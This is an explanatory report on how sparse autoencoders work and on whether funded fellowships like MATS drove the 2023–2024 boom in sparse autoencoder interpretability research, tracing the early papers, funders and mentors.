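# Funded fellowships such as MATS and the 2023 to 2024 boom in sparse autoencoder research

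## Sparse autoencoders, research fellowships and the question of cause

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model, in the hope of splitting those numbers into parts that a person can understand. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. At the end of 2022, a handful of people were trying SAEs on toy problems. In December 2024, the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda gave an invited talk on them. The abstract, *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024), describes them as "a big focus of recent mechanistic interpretability work".

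Many of the people who joined in between were newcomers on philanthropically funded fellowships, especially a mentorship programme called MATS. Over the same two years Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the theory and some of the results that made SAEs look promising, so it is not obvious whether the funding or the idea caused the boom. If fellowships can create a line of research, whoever picks the mentors is also picking what a young field studies, but the choice of mentors matters much less if fellowships mostly gave office space and a stipend to people who would have pursued the idea anyway.

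### Neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called the activation. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron, and the obvious way to study such a layer is to look for what makes each neuron fire.

Interpreting a neural network one neuron at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and knowing that one fired tells you very little about the input.

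The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked out on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). It assumes that the useful units are features rather than neurons, where a feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept or property of the input. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but if the directions only have to be *nearly* at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, because when one feature is active, a reading along any overlapping direction picks up some of it too.

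Whether the benefit of storing extra features outweighs the interference between them depends on how often the features are active. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

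How the features are read back also matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features sharing a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout that can set negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while a purely linear readout still leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

Superposition is a hypothesis about large models, and Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how much carries over from their toy models. A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with one on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training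 lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is a sum of a few overlapping feature directions, one can try to work backwards: given a great many activations, find a set of directions such that each activation is a weighted sum of just a few. This is dictionary learning, a problem much older than language models, and an SAE is a cheap way to attack it. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, the network has one hidden layer. It turns an activation x into a list of codes

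c = ReLU(Mx + b)

and rebuilds the activation from them as

x̂ = Mᵀc.

M is the dictionary, a matrix in which each row is one learned direction, called a latent. Multiplying x by M measures how far x points along each row, b shifts those measurements up or down, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The dictionary has more latents than the activations have dimensions. For a model whose activations had 512 numbers, Cunningham and colleagues could set a ratio of 2 and get 1,024 latents, and Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072.

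Using M to encode and its transpose Mᵀ to decode is called tying the weights. It builds in the assumption that the same direction both detects and defines a feature, and it halves the memory needed. Bricken and colleagues kept the two matrices separate, so a sparse autoencoder does not require tied weights.

Training adjusts M and b to make this loss small, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

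The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. With that term alone the codes could be dense, because nothing would favor using few latents over many. The second term is α times the L1 norm of c, the sum of the absolute values of the codes, so each active latent adds to the loss in proportion to its strength. A larger α makes the codes sparser and the reconstruction worse. Cunningham and colleagues also hold every row of M to unit length, because otherwise training could lower the L1 term by lengthening the rows and shrinking the codes to match.

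The L1 term removes codes that should be inactive, but it also shrinks those that should be active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) lists this shrinkage among the reasons for later designs. If a single feature has true strength 0.8 and its latent has code c, the loss is (0.8 − c)² + αc, which is smallest at c = 0.8 − α/2. With α = 0.1, the best code is 0.75, slightly below the true strength.

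A small example shows what the encoder can and cannot do. Three features, f1, f2 and f3, have unit-length directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. The SAE has the right dictionary, with f1, f2 and f3 as the rows of M, and b = 0.

If only the first feature is active, with x = 0.8·f1, the three measurements in Mx are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. ReLU removes the two negative numbers, which are interference, and leaves the codes (0.8, 0, 0). The reconstruction is exactly 0.8·f1.

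Suppose two features are active together, with x = 0.8·f1 + 0.6·f2. The measurement along f1 is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, because f2 points partly in the opposite direction. Along f2 it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and along f3 it is −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7. The codes are therefore (0.5, 0.2, 0). The right two latents are active, but both are too weak. The reconstruction misses 0.3·f1 + 0.4·f2, which has a squared length of 0.09 + 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.13.

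The answer was wrong even though the dictionary was perfect, only because two features were active at once. How serious this problem is depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is independently active 30% of the time, about a third of the activations with at least one active feature have two or more. At 1%, about one in a hundred do. The method relies on the assumption that real features are closer to the 1% case.

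The codes (0.8, 0.6, 0) would have rebuilt the second activation exactly, and a slower algorithm that searched for the best codes for each activation separately could have come close to them. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods of this kind but chose an SAE instead, partly because it can handle billions of activations, which they thought necessary. They also worried that a stronger method might find features that the language model cannot access, whereas an SAE is built much like the model's own layers.

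In real use, an SAE has to learn its dictionary of directions through training, and a low loss does not prove that it found the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data in which they knew every true feature, and the SAEs recovered 9% of them. This result is troubling, though it comes from a single synthetic set-up. Papers from the boom years tend to call the dictionary entries "features", but this report calls them latents, because they may or may not match a feature of the network.

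### How a fellowship works

The fellowships that trained many SAE researchers follow a common pattern, and MATS is the largest of those discussed here. MATS first stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. The program pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, and it selects the mentors first.

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024), the staff's account of the programme's fifth round, describes how mentors and fellows are selected. Prospective mentors first send in an expression of interest. The programme's executives then weigh how much the mentor's research agenda might reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what experts they trust think of it, how experienced the mentor is, and what the mentor would otherwise do with the time. After that, applicants apply to particular mentors,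 who generally set demanding questions and tasks and choose the people they want. The fellows under one mentor form a stream.

A research phase of about ten weeks follows, most of it in Berkeley, California. Mentors meet their fellows at least once a week. Each fellow writes a research plan about halfway through and presents the results at the end. The programme also provides housing, an office and a research manager who keeps the project on track. Fellows can apply for an extension, which lasted about four months during the boom. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page lists extensions of 6 to 12 months.

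The staff found that mentors most often "shaped" projects, while some assigned a topic or offered a list. MATS was aware that fellows might defer too much. On its fundraising page, it describes telling them to "download but don't defer" to a mentor's views, and it notes that several switched mentors when their interests diverged. Still, someone who applies to an interpretability mentor has already chosen a broad subject before the program starts. Drew and colleagues wrote that, with about 60 fellows in a field of perhaps 500 technical researchers, backing too many mentors of one style might "unintentionally steer" the make-up of the whole field.

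MATS names two large philanthropic funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy files its MATS grants under "capacity building" for global catastrophic risks, a category that concerns people and institutions rather than any research method. Smaller donors gave through Manifund, a platform that also gives budgets to regrantors, individuals who award grants at their own discretion. During the boom, a separate organisation, AI Safety Support, paid the stipends. After the programme, alumni could apply for individual grants from bodies such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which is also supported by donors. None of these funders needed a view on SAEs for its money to end up supporting SAE research. They could still influence research topics in one way, because Drew and colleagues write that the size of a cohort depended partly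 on how enthusiastic funders were about that round's mentors.

### What "boom" means and how to count it

The boom was a steep rise, between late 2022 and the end of 2024, in work on SAEs and in the share of interpretability researchers doing it. There is no official count, and the available counts differ on the shape of the rise.

Much of this research first appeared as posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. The forum's topic page, *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, lists one post from 2022, about 20 from 2023, about 100 from 2024 and about 40 from 2025, which looks like a boom and a bust. But MATS draws its fellows from this same community, so these counts will tend to make the fellowships look important.

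Academic papers follow a different curve. Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing: 1 from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026 up to mid-October. They rightly warn against reading these counts as growth, because they searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards and counted a 2024 preprint under 2025 if a conference published it that year. Even so, the counts give little sign that the field collapsed after 2024.

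A third count, in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), covers mechanistic interpretability as a whole. A search for that phrase in Scopus, a database of academic publications, returned 3 items for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. The growth is consistent with a boom, but the totals are small. LessWrong had around four times as many posts on SAEs alone in 2024, which suggests that Scopus missed most of the activity.

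*MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* puts mechanistic interpretability at a fifth of the programme's final projects. Staff put interpretability in general at 44% of fellows' research the following winter, but that category is broader, so the increase is smaller than it looks.

None of these counts records who paid for the work or who chose the topic. Finding that out requires looking at individual people and papers.

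### Three explanations

The first possibility is that the fellowships created the surge. On this view, without them there would have been a few company papers and little else, because newcomers lacked the income and supervision to take up a technical method. Adrià Garriga Alonso, a MATS mentor writing as agarriga, offers some support for this in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, where he attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the "sheer amount of excitable young people he was mentoring". He was close to events, but he says he did not follow the peak of the hype at the time, and he places Cunningham and colleagues at Conjecture, a company not listed among the affiliations on their paper. His recollection is good evidence of how the surge felt to a mentor, but weaker evidence of what caused it.

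On the path explanation, the idea was already spreading from Anthropic's published work, and the fellowships were one convenient way to start working on it. People who wanted to work on SAEs applied to mentors who worked on them. Without the programme, they would have done something similar at a university, at a company or on their own, perhaps a few months later.

Amplification lies between the two. The surge began for other reasons, but the fellowships made it bigger and changed which models people studied, which tools they shared, and which questions seemed worth ten weeks of a newcomer's time.

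These accounts lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | When SAE work should rise | Work outside the programmes | If mentors lose interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | In step with the cohorts, with little before them | Scarce, late, and mostly by former fellows | SAE work falls steeply everywhere |
| Path | After influential papers, whatever the fellowship calendar | Plentiful, and starting at about the same time | Fellows change topic, and the total hardly moves |
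| Amplification | After influential papers, then faster once cohorts begin | Present from the start, but leaning on fellows' tools and questions | The fellows' share drops, and work elsewhere goes on with a different emphasis |

The timing test is weaker than it looks because the cohorts and the papers overlap. About a dozen posts on LessWrong's list predate Anthropic's SAE paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on 4 October 2023, so that paper cannot have started the activity. But Anthropic's earlier paper on superposition may have. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes the work that led to Cunningham and colleagues' paper as an independent response to the superposition paper. Cunningham and colleagues' paper also lists MATS among its affiliations, so it counts as both a case of an idea spreading from Anthropic and a case of a fellowship producing SAE research.

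Fellows' research also influenced Anthropic. Tristan Hume, one of the main contributors to the superposition paper, wrote on the MATS fundraising page that research by one fellow, Marius Hobbhahn, had helped inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team. If so, Anthropic's idea and the fellows' work are not fully separate causes of the boom, even at the start.

It is also unclear whether MATS chose the topic. In the comments on the retrospective, a reader who works in AI policy argued that MATS has a lot of influence over what fellows care about because it selects both them and their mentors. Someone replying for the programme said that interpretability drew the most interest from both would-be mentors and applicants. If both claims are true, as they can be, MATS amplified existing interest in interpretability by recruiting from an already enthusiastic pool and concentrating that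 enthusiasm.

The test of what happens when mentors lose interest is also confounded, because mentors may drop a method after disappointing results that researchers outside the programmes can read too. A fall in research everywhere would fit the claim that the fellowships created the boom, but it would equally fit everyone losing confidence in the method at once. The informative comparison is how far research fell among fellows and how far it fell among people who never had a MATS mentor.

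The counterfactual, or what would have happened without the programme or grant, can also differ between a fellow and the field. A fellowship can be decisive for a person who would otherwise have stayed in a software job, yet make no difference to the field if someone else would have written much the same paper that spring. MATS asks its fellows what they would have been doing without it, but their answers are more useful for judging its effect on them than on the field. Even a fellow who answers "independent alignment research" may not mean research on sparse autoencoders.

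## The first results on language models, 2022 to October 2023

### From word embeddings to toy data

Researchers applied dictionary learning to language models before Anthropic or MATS took it up. Bricken and colleagues trace this work to word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that older systems used to represent words, and one of the papers they cite applied a sparse autoencoder to them. In 2021, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun extended the approach to transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, in *Transformer Visualization via Dictionary Learning*. Olshausen had worked on sparse coding for decades, and in 1997 he and David Field published a paper on how it might apply to the visual cortex.

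Yun's group studied the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the group applied dictionary learning to all the layers at once. Bricken and colleagues call the resulting dictionary undercomplete, meaning it had fewer directions than the space had dimensions. Such a dictionary can contain interpretable directions, but it has too few to represent the extra features that superposition allows.

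In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues gave researchers a reason to look for those extra features. Besides their toy experiments, they set out three ways to deal with superposition: train models that do not have it, use dictionary learning on models that do, or combine the two. Anthropic's team later tried all three. Brian Chen, one of its researchers, trained networks in which usually only one neuron fired at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. This persuaded the team that the first approach would not be enough. The team also had trouble with standard dictionary learning, which overfitted.

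In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, three researchers at an AI safety company, posted their first results on dictionary learning as Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They cited Anthropic's recent results as their motive. They built artificial activations out of known features, with twice as many features as dimensions, and made some features more common than others and some likely to appear together. They then trained an SAE on these activations. To measure how well its latents matched the known features, they found the latent closest in direction to each feature and averaged the cosines of the angles between these pairs, so a score of 1 would mean perfect recovery.

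The SAE recovered the features almost completely, to the researchers' "slight surprise". They had thought it might learn directions that reconstructed the data well but weren't the true features. It also worked across an almost tenfold range of sparsity penalties, and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than the true number of features. Recovery was far poorer in Korznikov and colleagues' later test, which suggests that such a result depends heavily on how the artificial data is made. But in 2022 the result meant that newcomers could start with a very simple method.

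The same report's results on real language models were much less encouraging. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge trained a small six-layer transformer and ran SAEs on its neurons. Nobody knows the true features of such a model, so they relied on indirect signs. One was whether dictionaries of different sizes resembled each other, as they should if both had found the true features. Often the dictionaries did not match. The researchers offered "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features in a 256-dimensional space, and warned that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training the models had. Sharkey later regretted giving the number because people read too much into it, and he strongly suspected that he and his colleagues had not trained those SAEs for long enough. A follow-up in April 2023, on a tiny model with only 64 neurons in the layer studied, gave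 results much more like those on the toy data. One latent responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

The team said it was publishing unfinished work so that others could start sooner. In a later comment on the report, Sharkey estimated that it had given the superposition agenda "somewhere between 0.1 to 4 counterfactual months of progress". He had every reason to think well of the work, yet even his upper estimate implies that someone else would soon have made the same progress.

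### Replications in the summer of 2023

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so anyone who wanted to build on the result had to write their own. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, posted on 2 June 2023, reproduced the artificial-data experiment with open code. According to the post, Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and, more recently, Adam Shai had also reproduced the result. Sharkey and his co-authors had thanked Bricken for comments on their December report, and had tested an idea from his 2022 work, that autoencoders trained on noisy data become sparse by themselves.

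Bricken and colleagues credit Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith with a partial public replication. Smith appears as Logan Riggs on the preprint of the paper that followed. The June post included a short plan to repeat the experiment on small transformers, automatically measure how interpretable the latents were, and move to larger models. Cunningham and Smith invited others to join and wrote that they would be working on this "in the lead-up to SERI MATS", as MATS was then called.

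The replication began before the fellowship's training phase opened on 5 June, so the stipend cannot have paid for it. But applications to SERI MATS had been due by 7 May, and the program's call listed Sharkey among the mentors. By 2 June at least one of the replicators evidently expected to take part. The prospect of a summer working on SAEs may have encouraged the replication.

The pace then picked up, with six follow-up posts linking back to Conjecture's report between 2 June and 17 July. They included a replication on small transformers, an explainer for beginners and a tentative claim of more than 600 interpretable latents in a small model. The last was Cunningham's *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, which he labelled as work from the MATS summer 2023 cohort. That cohort's in-person research phase had started only a week earlier.

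Cunningham used a scoring method that OpenAI had released that spring. One language model reads passages where a latent is active and writes a short explanation. A second model uses the explanation to predict how active the latent will be on other text. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the latent's actual activity. On a layer of neurons, the latents scored higher than the neurons themselves. On the residual stream, they at first scored no better than the raw coordinates, which Cunningham found "somewhat disappointing".

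The cause was the test, which took half of its scoring passages from those where the direction was strongest and half from random text. Some raw coordinates stay high throughout a passage full of numbers, so an explanation like "numeric values" can separate the two kinds of passage while predicting nothing about the individual tokens. When Cunningham scored the two halves separately, the latents scored higher than the raw coordinates on both. Most of the scores in the paper that came two months later combine the two kinds of passage in the same way, so they could mislead for the same reason.

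### The September paper

Cunningham and colleagues submitted their paper on 15 September 2023. They worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, language models with roughly 70 million and 410 million parameters. EleutherAI, an open research group that organises much of its work on the chat platform Discord, had released both models publicly.

Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with four other sets of directions. The first was the raw coordinates of the residual stream, which are its counterpart to neurons, and the second was random directions. The third came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The fourth came from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is least like a bell curve, the shape that a mix of many unrelated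 signals produces. Neither PCA nor ICA can find more directions than the activations have dimensions.

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions of each kind in each layer of Pythia-70M. The latents scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but ICA matched them by layer 4, and in the final layer they were barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues thought the scoring method might explain part of this decline, because directions in late layers are often easier to interpret from the text the model outputs next than from the text it has just processed.

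The absolute scores were modest. The first five latents in one layer, which the researchers listed without selecting them, scored as follows.

| What the latent responds to, according to GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
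| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The average is about 0.31, and the explanation of the second latent was worse than useless.

Outperforming the raw coordinates of the residual stream is also weaker evidence than it seems, because there was little reason to expect features to line up with individual coordinates, and the researchers found those coordinates no more interpretable than random directions. ICA was the strongest alternative, but it was at a disadvantage because it ran slowly and was fitted to only about 4 million activations. Dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions were about as interpretable as large ones, so a high interpretability score alone is not evidence of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. The small dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, which was still a reason to prefer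 large ones.

A second experiment tested whether the latents had anything to do with the model's behaviour. It used indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The right answer is Bob. If the first sentence mentions Vanessa instead of Bob, the right answer is Vanessa. The researchers ran the model on the Vanessa version and recorded the code of every latent at one layer. Then they ran it on the Bob version and changed a chosen set of latents to their Vanessa values:

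x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

Here x is the original activation, fⱼ is the direction of latent j, cⱼ is its code on the Bob sentence and c̄ⱼ is its code on the Vanessa sentence. If a latent has code 0.2 for Bob and 0.9 for Vanessa, the edit adds 0.7 times its direction. The rest of the activation, including the part the SAE doesn't capture, doesn't change.

They then measured how far the edited model's predictions were from those on the real Vanessa sentence, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. An automated search ranked the latents by how much each one helped, averaged over 50 examples. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, editing a small number of latents moved the predictions closer to the target than editing the same number of PCA directions, and the edits were smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the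 advantage came partly from sparsity. Unlike PCA, the sparser dictionaries left the predictions some way from the target even when every latent was edited, because the SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly.

This is stronger evidence than the interpretability scores because it does not depend on how well a language model writes explanations. But it covers only one simple task, and PCA is not a strong baseline.

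The researchers also looked closely at a few latents. One responded almost entirely to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. Others responded only to the apostrophes in words like "we'll" or "don't". The researchers had searched for these examples, so they show what an SAE can find but are weak evidence of what a typical latent does.

When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 25 is equivalent to choosing among 25 equally likely options. The rise adds about 0.47 to the average loss per token (the natural logarithm of 40/25). That is a lot of damage from altering one layer, and it means that someone who understood every latent would still miss much of what the model uses. The team's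 announcement, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, acknowledges that they had not found all the features. It also reports a perplexity rise of only 2.6 in an unreleased experiment on a different model, GPT-2 small, after training the SAE to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

### An hour on one graphics card

Cunningham and colleagues trained each SAE on 5 to 50 million activations, and a run took under an hour on a single A40, a graphics card made for data centres. The short training time may have done as much for the method's popularity as any of the scores. Nobody knows in advance how large the dictionary or how strong the sparsity penalty should be, so research on SAEs involves a lot of trial and error. When each attempt takes under an hour, a beginner can make dozens in a few weeks. The Pythia models and the text the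 team ran through them were also public, so no part of the training required a job at an AI company.

Scoring was the expensive part because explaining and testing each latent took calls to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Cunningham had therefore scored only 40 to 150 directions per dictionary in July. OpenAI donated credits for the calls through a programme for researchers, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided the computing power through EleutherAI.

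SAE research did not need a large cluster, so what researchers lacked was months of free time and someone experienced to ask, rather than computing power that a funder could buy. A fellowship supplies both. But a determined person could also live on savings and find advice on Discord, so the low cost of experiments also makes it easier to imagine the boom happening without the programmes.

### Who paid, and who supervised

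In their acknowledgements, the five researchers thank three sources of philanthropic support. Riggs had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, Robert Huben had one from Open Philanthropy, and Cunningham was "greatly helped by the MATS program, funded by AI Safety Support". The researchers mention no grant for Aidan Ewart, who listed EleutherAI and the Bristol AI Safety Centre as his affiliations, or for Sharkey, who had moved from Conjecture to Apollo Research, a new AI safety organisation.

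MATS's page for Cunningham and colleagues' paper lists Cunningham as the MATS fellow. He, Ewart and Riggs are credited as equal contributors, so MATS supported one of the three people who did most of the work. Philanthropic money in general supported at least two of the three, as well as Huben. How much of the paper to attribute to funding therefore depends on whether the question is about MATS or about philanthropic funding in general.

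Cunningham's dates fit the programme closely. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* gives 10 July to 1 September for the research phase and 18 September for the start of the extension, and the paper came out between those last two dates. His mentor was probably Sharkey, who was one of that summer's 15 mentors and later wrote, in a comment on the Conjecture report, that he had supervised the project. Neither source explicitly pairs the two men, and in the July post Cunningham thanked Sharkey as a collaborator without naming a mentor.

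If Sharkey was his mentor, Cunningham's choice of topic looks straightforward. Cunningham had already spent part of the spring replicating Sharkey's work, so MATS did not need to steer him towards SAEs, and Sharkey, their leading advocate, was already on the programme's list of mentors. About a quarter of that summer's fellows told MATS that they had total control over their research direction, another quarter took an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the rest were in between.

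In the announcement, the team described the effort as four months' work by three main researchers, which suggests that it began around the middle of May, a few weeks before the programme opened. Without MATS, Riggs and Ewart would still have been working on SAEs, and Sharkey could still have advised them, but they would have lost some or all of Cunningham's time. He was the team's contact for the automated scoring and for the experiments on neurons, so the most likely result is a later or thinner paper. This is a guess, though a reasonable one, because half of the cohort said they might have spent the summer on independent research anyway.

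The project also recruited outside the programme. Both the July post and the September announcement invited researchers to join a channel on EleutherAI's Discord server. Joining did not require admission to the fellowship, which rejected about 85% of applicants that summer.

### *Towards Monosemanticity*

On 4 October 2023, nineteen days after Cunningham and colleagues' first version, Anthropic published its own results. Bricken and colleagues studied a far simpler language model in far more depth. It had one layer with 512 neurons, and they trained it on 100 billion tokens to make its features as clean as possible. They collected 8 billion activations, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues had used for any one SAE, and trained dictionaries with up to 256 times as many latents as the model had neurons.

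| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M (six layers) and Pythia-410M | A purpose-built model with one layer |
| Activations studied | Mainly the residual stream | 512 neurons |
| Activations per SAE | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Dictionary size, relative to the layer | 0.5 to 8 times | 1 to 256 times |
| Main check on interpretability | Automated scoring | Blind human scoring, plus automated scoring |
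| Cost of using the reconstruction | Perplexity rises from 25 to 40 | 21% of the damage from removing the neurons |

They mostly studied one dictionary with 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron matched this latent; the closest responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Turning the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic. Other latents responded to DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters.

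The team picked those examples because they were easy to check. To assess typical latents, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored a random sample of latents and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not even guess what the neuron responded to. Jermyn was the only rater and was judging his own team's work, but his personal judgment is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

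Automated scoring with Claude also gave the latents higher scores than the neurons, but a control experiment raised a doubt about this method. The team shuffled the language model's weights, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. These latents had a higher median score than the ones from the real model. Many of them simply responded to a single token, which is easy to explain and predict. Jermyn's scores, by contrast, were higher for the real model. The control experiment raises the same doubt about the main comparison in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which relies on the same kind of automated score, but it does not affect their editing experiment.

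Bricken and colleagues also trained a second language model from a different random start. For each latent from the first model, they found the latent from the second that was active on the most similar text. The median correlation between these pairs was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Such similarity would be less likely if the latents were artifacts of the SAEs.

In larger dictionaries, a single feature could divide into several more specific ones, which the team called feature splitting. With 512 latents, one responded to base64. With 4,096, three did, and the team could not at first tell what the third represented. They later found that it responded to base64 that encodes readable text. Feature splitting suggests that the number of features researchers find depends partly on the dictionary size they choose.

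"Towards Monosemanticity" reported that the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of what the neurons contributed to the model's predictions, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary. It advised taking these figures "with a significant grain of salt". In informal tests, replacing the neurons with a small ordinary network had produced similarly high percentages without explaining anything.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had studied a one-layer model, far simpler than a useful one, and outside work gave them reason to think their findings would generalise. They cited SAE results on models with several layers, and named Cunningham and colleagues' paper as a sign that the method could work on larger models. They also credited Sharkey's group for focusing on SAEs when Anthropic was "only exploring it as one of several approaches in parallel". Within Anthropic, Bricken had built the first SAE and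 argued for the approach.

Bricken and colleagues called the outside work independent, and different people did run it with different money, but the two groups were in regular contact. Bricken had commented on Conjecture's report and reproduced its main result. Jermyn had given feedback on drafts of Cunningham and colleagues' paper, and four of that paper's five authors had commented on Anthropic's. By October, neither group could easily have said exactly which of its ideas it would have had without the other.

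Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic had invited to comment, published a replication alongside the paper. He trained SAEs on a different one-layer model and released two of them with a tutorial and some rough training code. Anyone interested could load one and start examining its latents right away.

### How a fellow influenced Anthropic

MATS research also influenced Anthropic, starting before most of the work described above. In a note on Manifund, Tristan Hume credited Marius Hobbhahn's MATS research with informing the Anthropic team's strategy. Hume was well placed to know, since he had led an early version of the dictionary learning project before handing it over to a colleague, but he did not say which research he meant.

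It was almost certainly Hobbhahn's series on memorisation. On 5 January 2023, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), with Hume among the core contributors, extended the toy models to small datasets in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. They found that a small network with little data tends to memorise individual examples in superposition, but stores general features instead once it has enough data. Hobbhahn, a fellow in the winter 2022–23 cohort, replicated part of this within a month in *More findings on memorization and double descent*, then tested variations. In the second post, *More findings on maximal data dimension*, he thanked Evan Hubinger, Nanda, Jermyn and Chris Olah for mentorship and feedback. Olah led Anthropic's interpretability research and Jermyn worked on it, so the team knew Hobbhahn's results first-hand.

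Bricken and colleagues cite Hobbhahn twice, once for the replication and once in connection with the design of the SAE. Anthropic's SAE subtracts a learned offset from the activation before encoding it and adds the offset back at the end, whereas the encoder in Cunningham and colleagues' version works on the activation directly. In tests on toy data that was not centred on zero, the SAE failed without the offset. Bricken and colleagues wrote that Hobbhahn's observations had motivated these tests, and they put the offset first when they listed their modifications in rough order of importance.

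A MATS fellow made a fairly small but traceable contribution to the most influential SAE paper of 2023, although his own project was about memorisation. Anthropic might well have found the problem without him. He picked up Anthropic's result within weeks of its publication, people at Anthropic advised him, and part of what he found went into Anthropic's next design. Hobbhahn then co-founded Apollo Research, where Sharkey was working by the time the September paper came out.

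### What the order of events rules out

The use of SAEs on language models began outside the fellowships. Researchers at a company published the first results on superposition, Anthropic was exploring the same method independently, and academics had used similar methods for years. Substantial work would therefore have happened at this first stage without MATS. Anthropic would very probably have published *Towards Monosemanticity* anyway, perhaps a little later and with less confidence that the method worked beyond one layer.

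A simple version of the path story also fits the dates poorly, because Cunningham, Riggs, Ewart and Huben were working on SAEs months before *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared. They followed Anthropic's account of the problem and Conjecture's proposal for solving it. The sequence depends most on the toy models paper, because the Conjecture report, Hobbhahn's posts and both autumn papers start from it.

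The idea also seems to have spread mostly within the AI safety community. When Cunningham's team announced its paper, a commenter listed seven academic papers on sparse networks and pointed out that most citations in the introduction were to other safety groups. A team member conceded "a big hole in my knowledge", and a later version of the paper cites three of the seven. Academic work on dictionary learning had been available all along, but these newcomers took up the subject because a prominent AI company described an urgent problem on the websites they already read.

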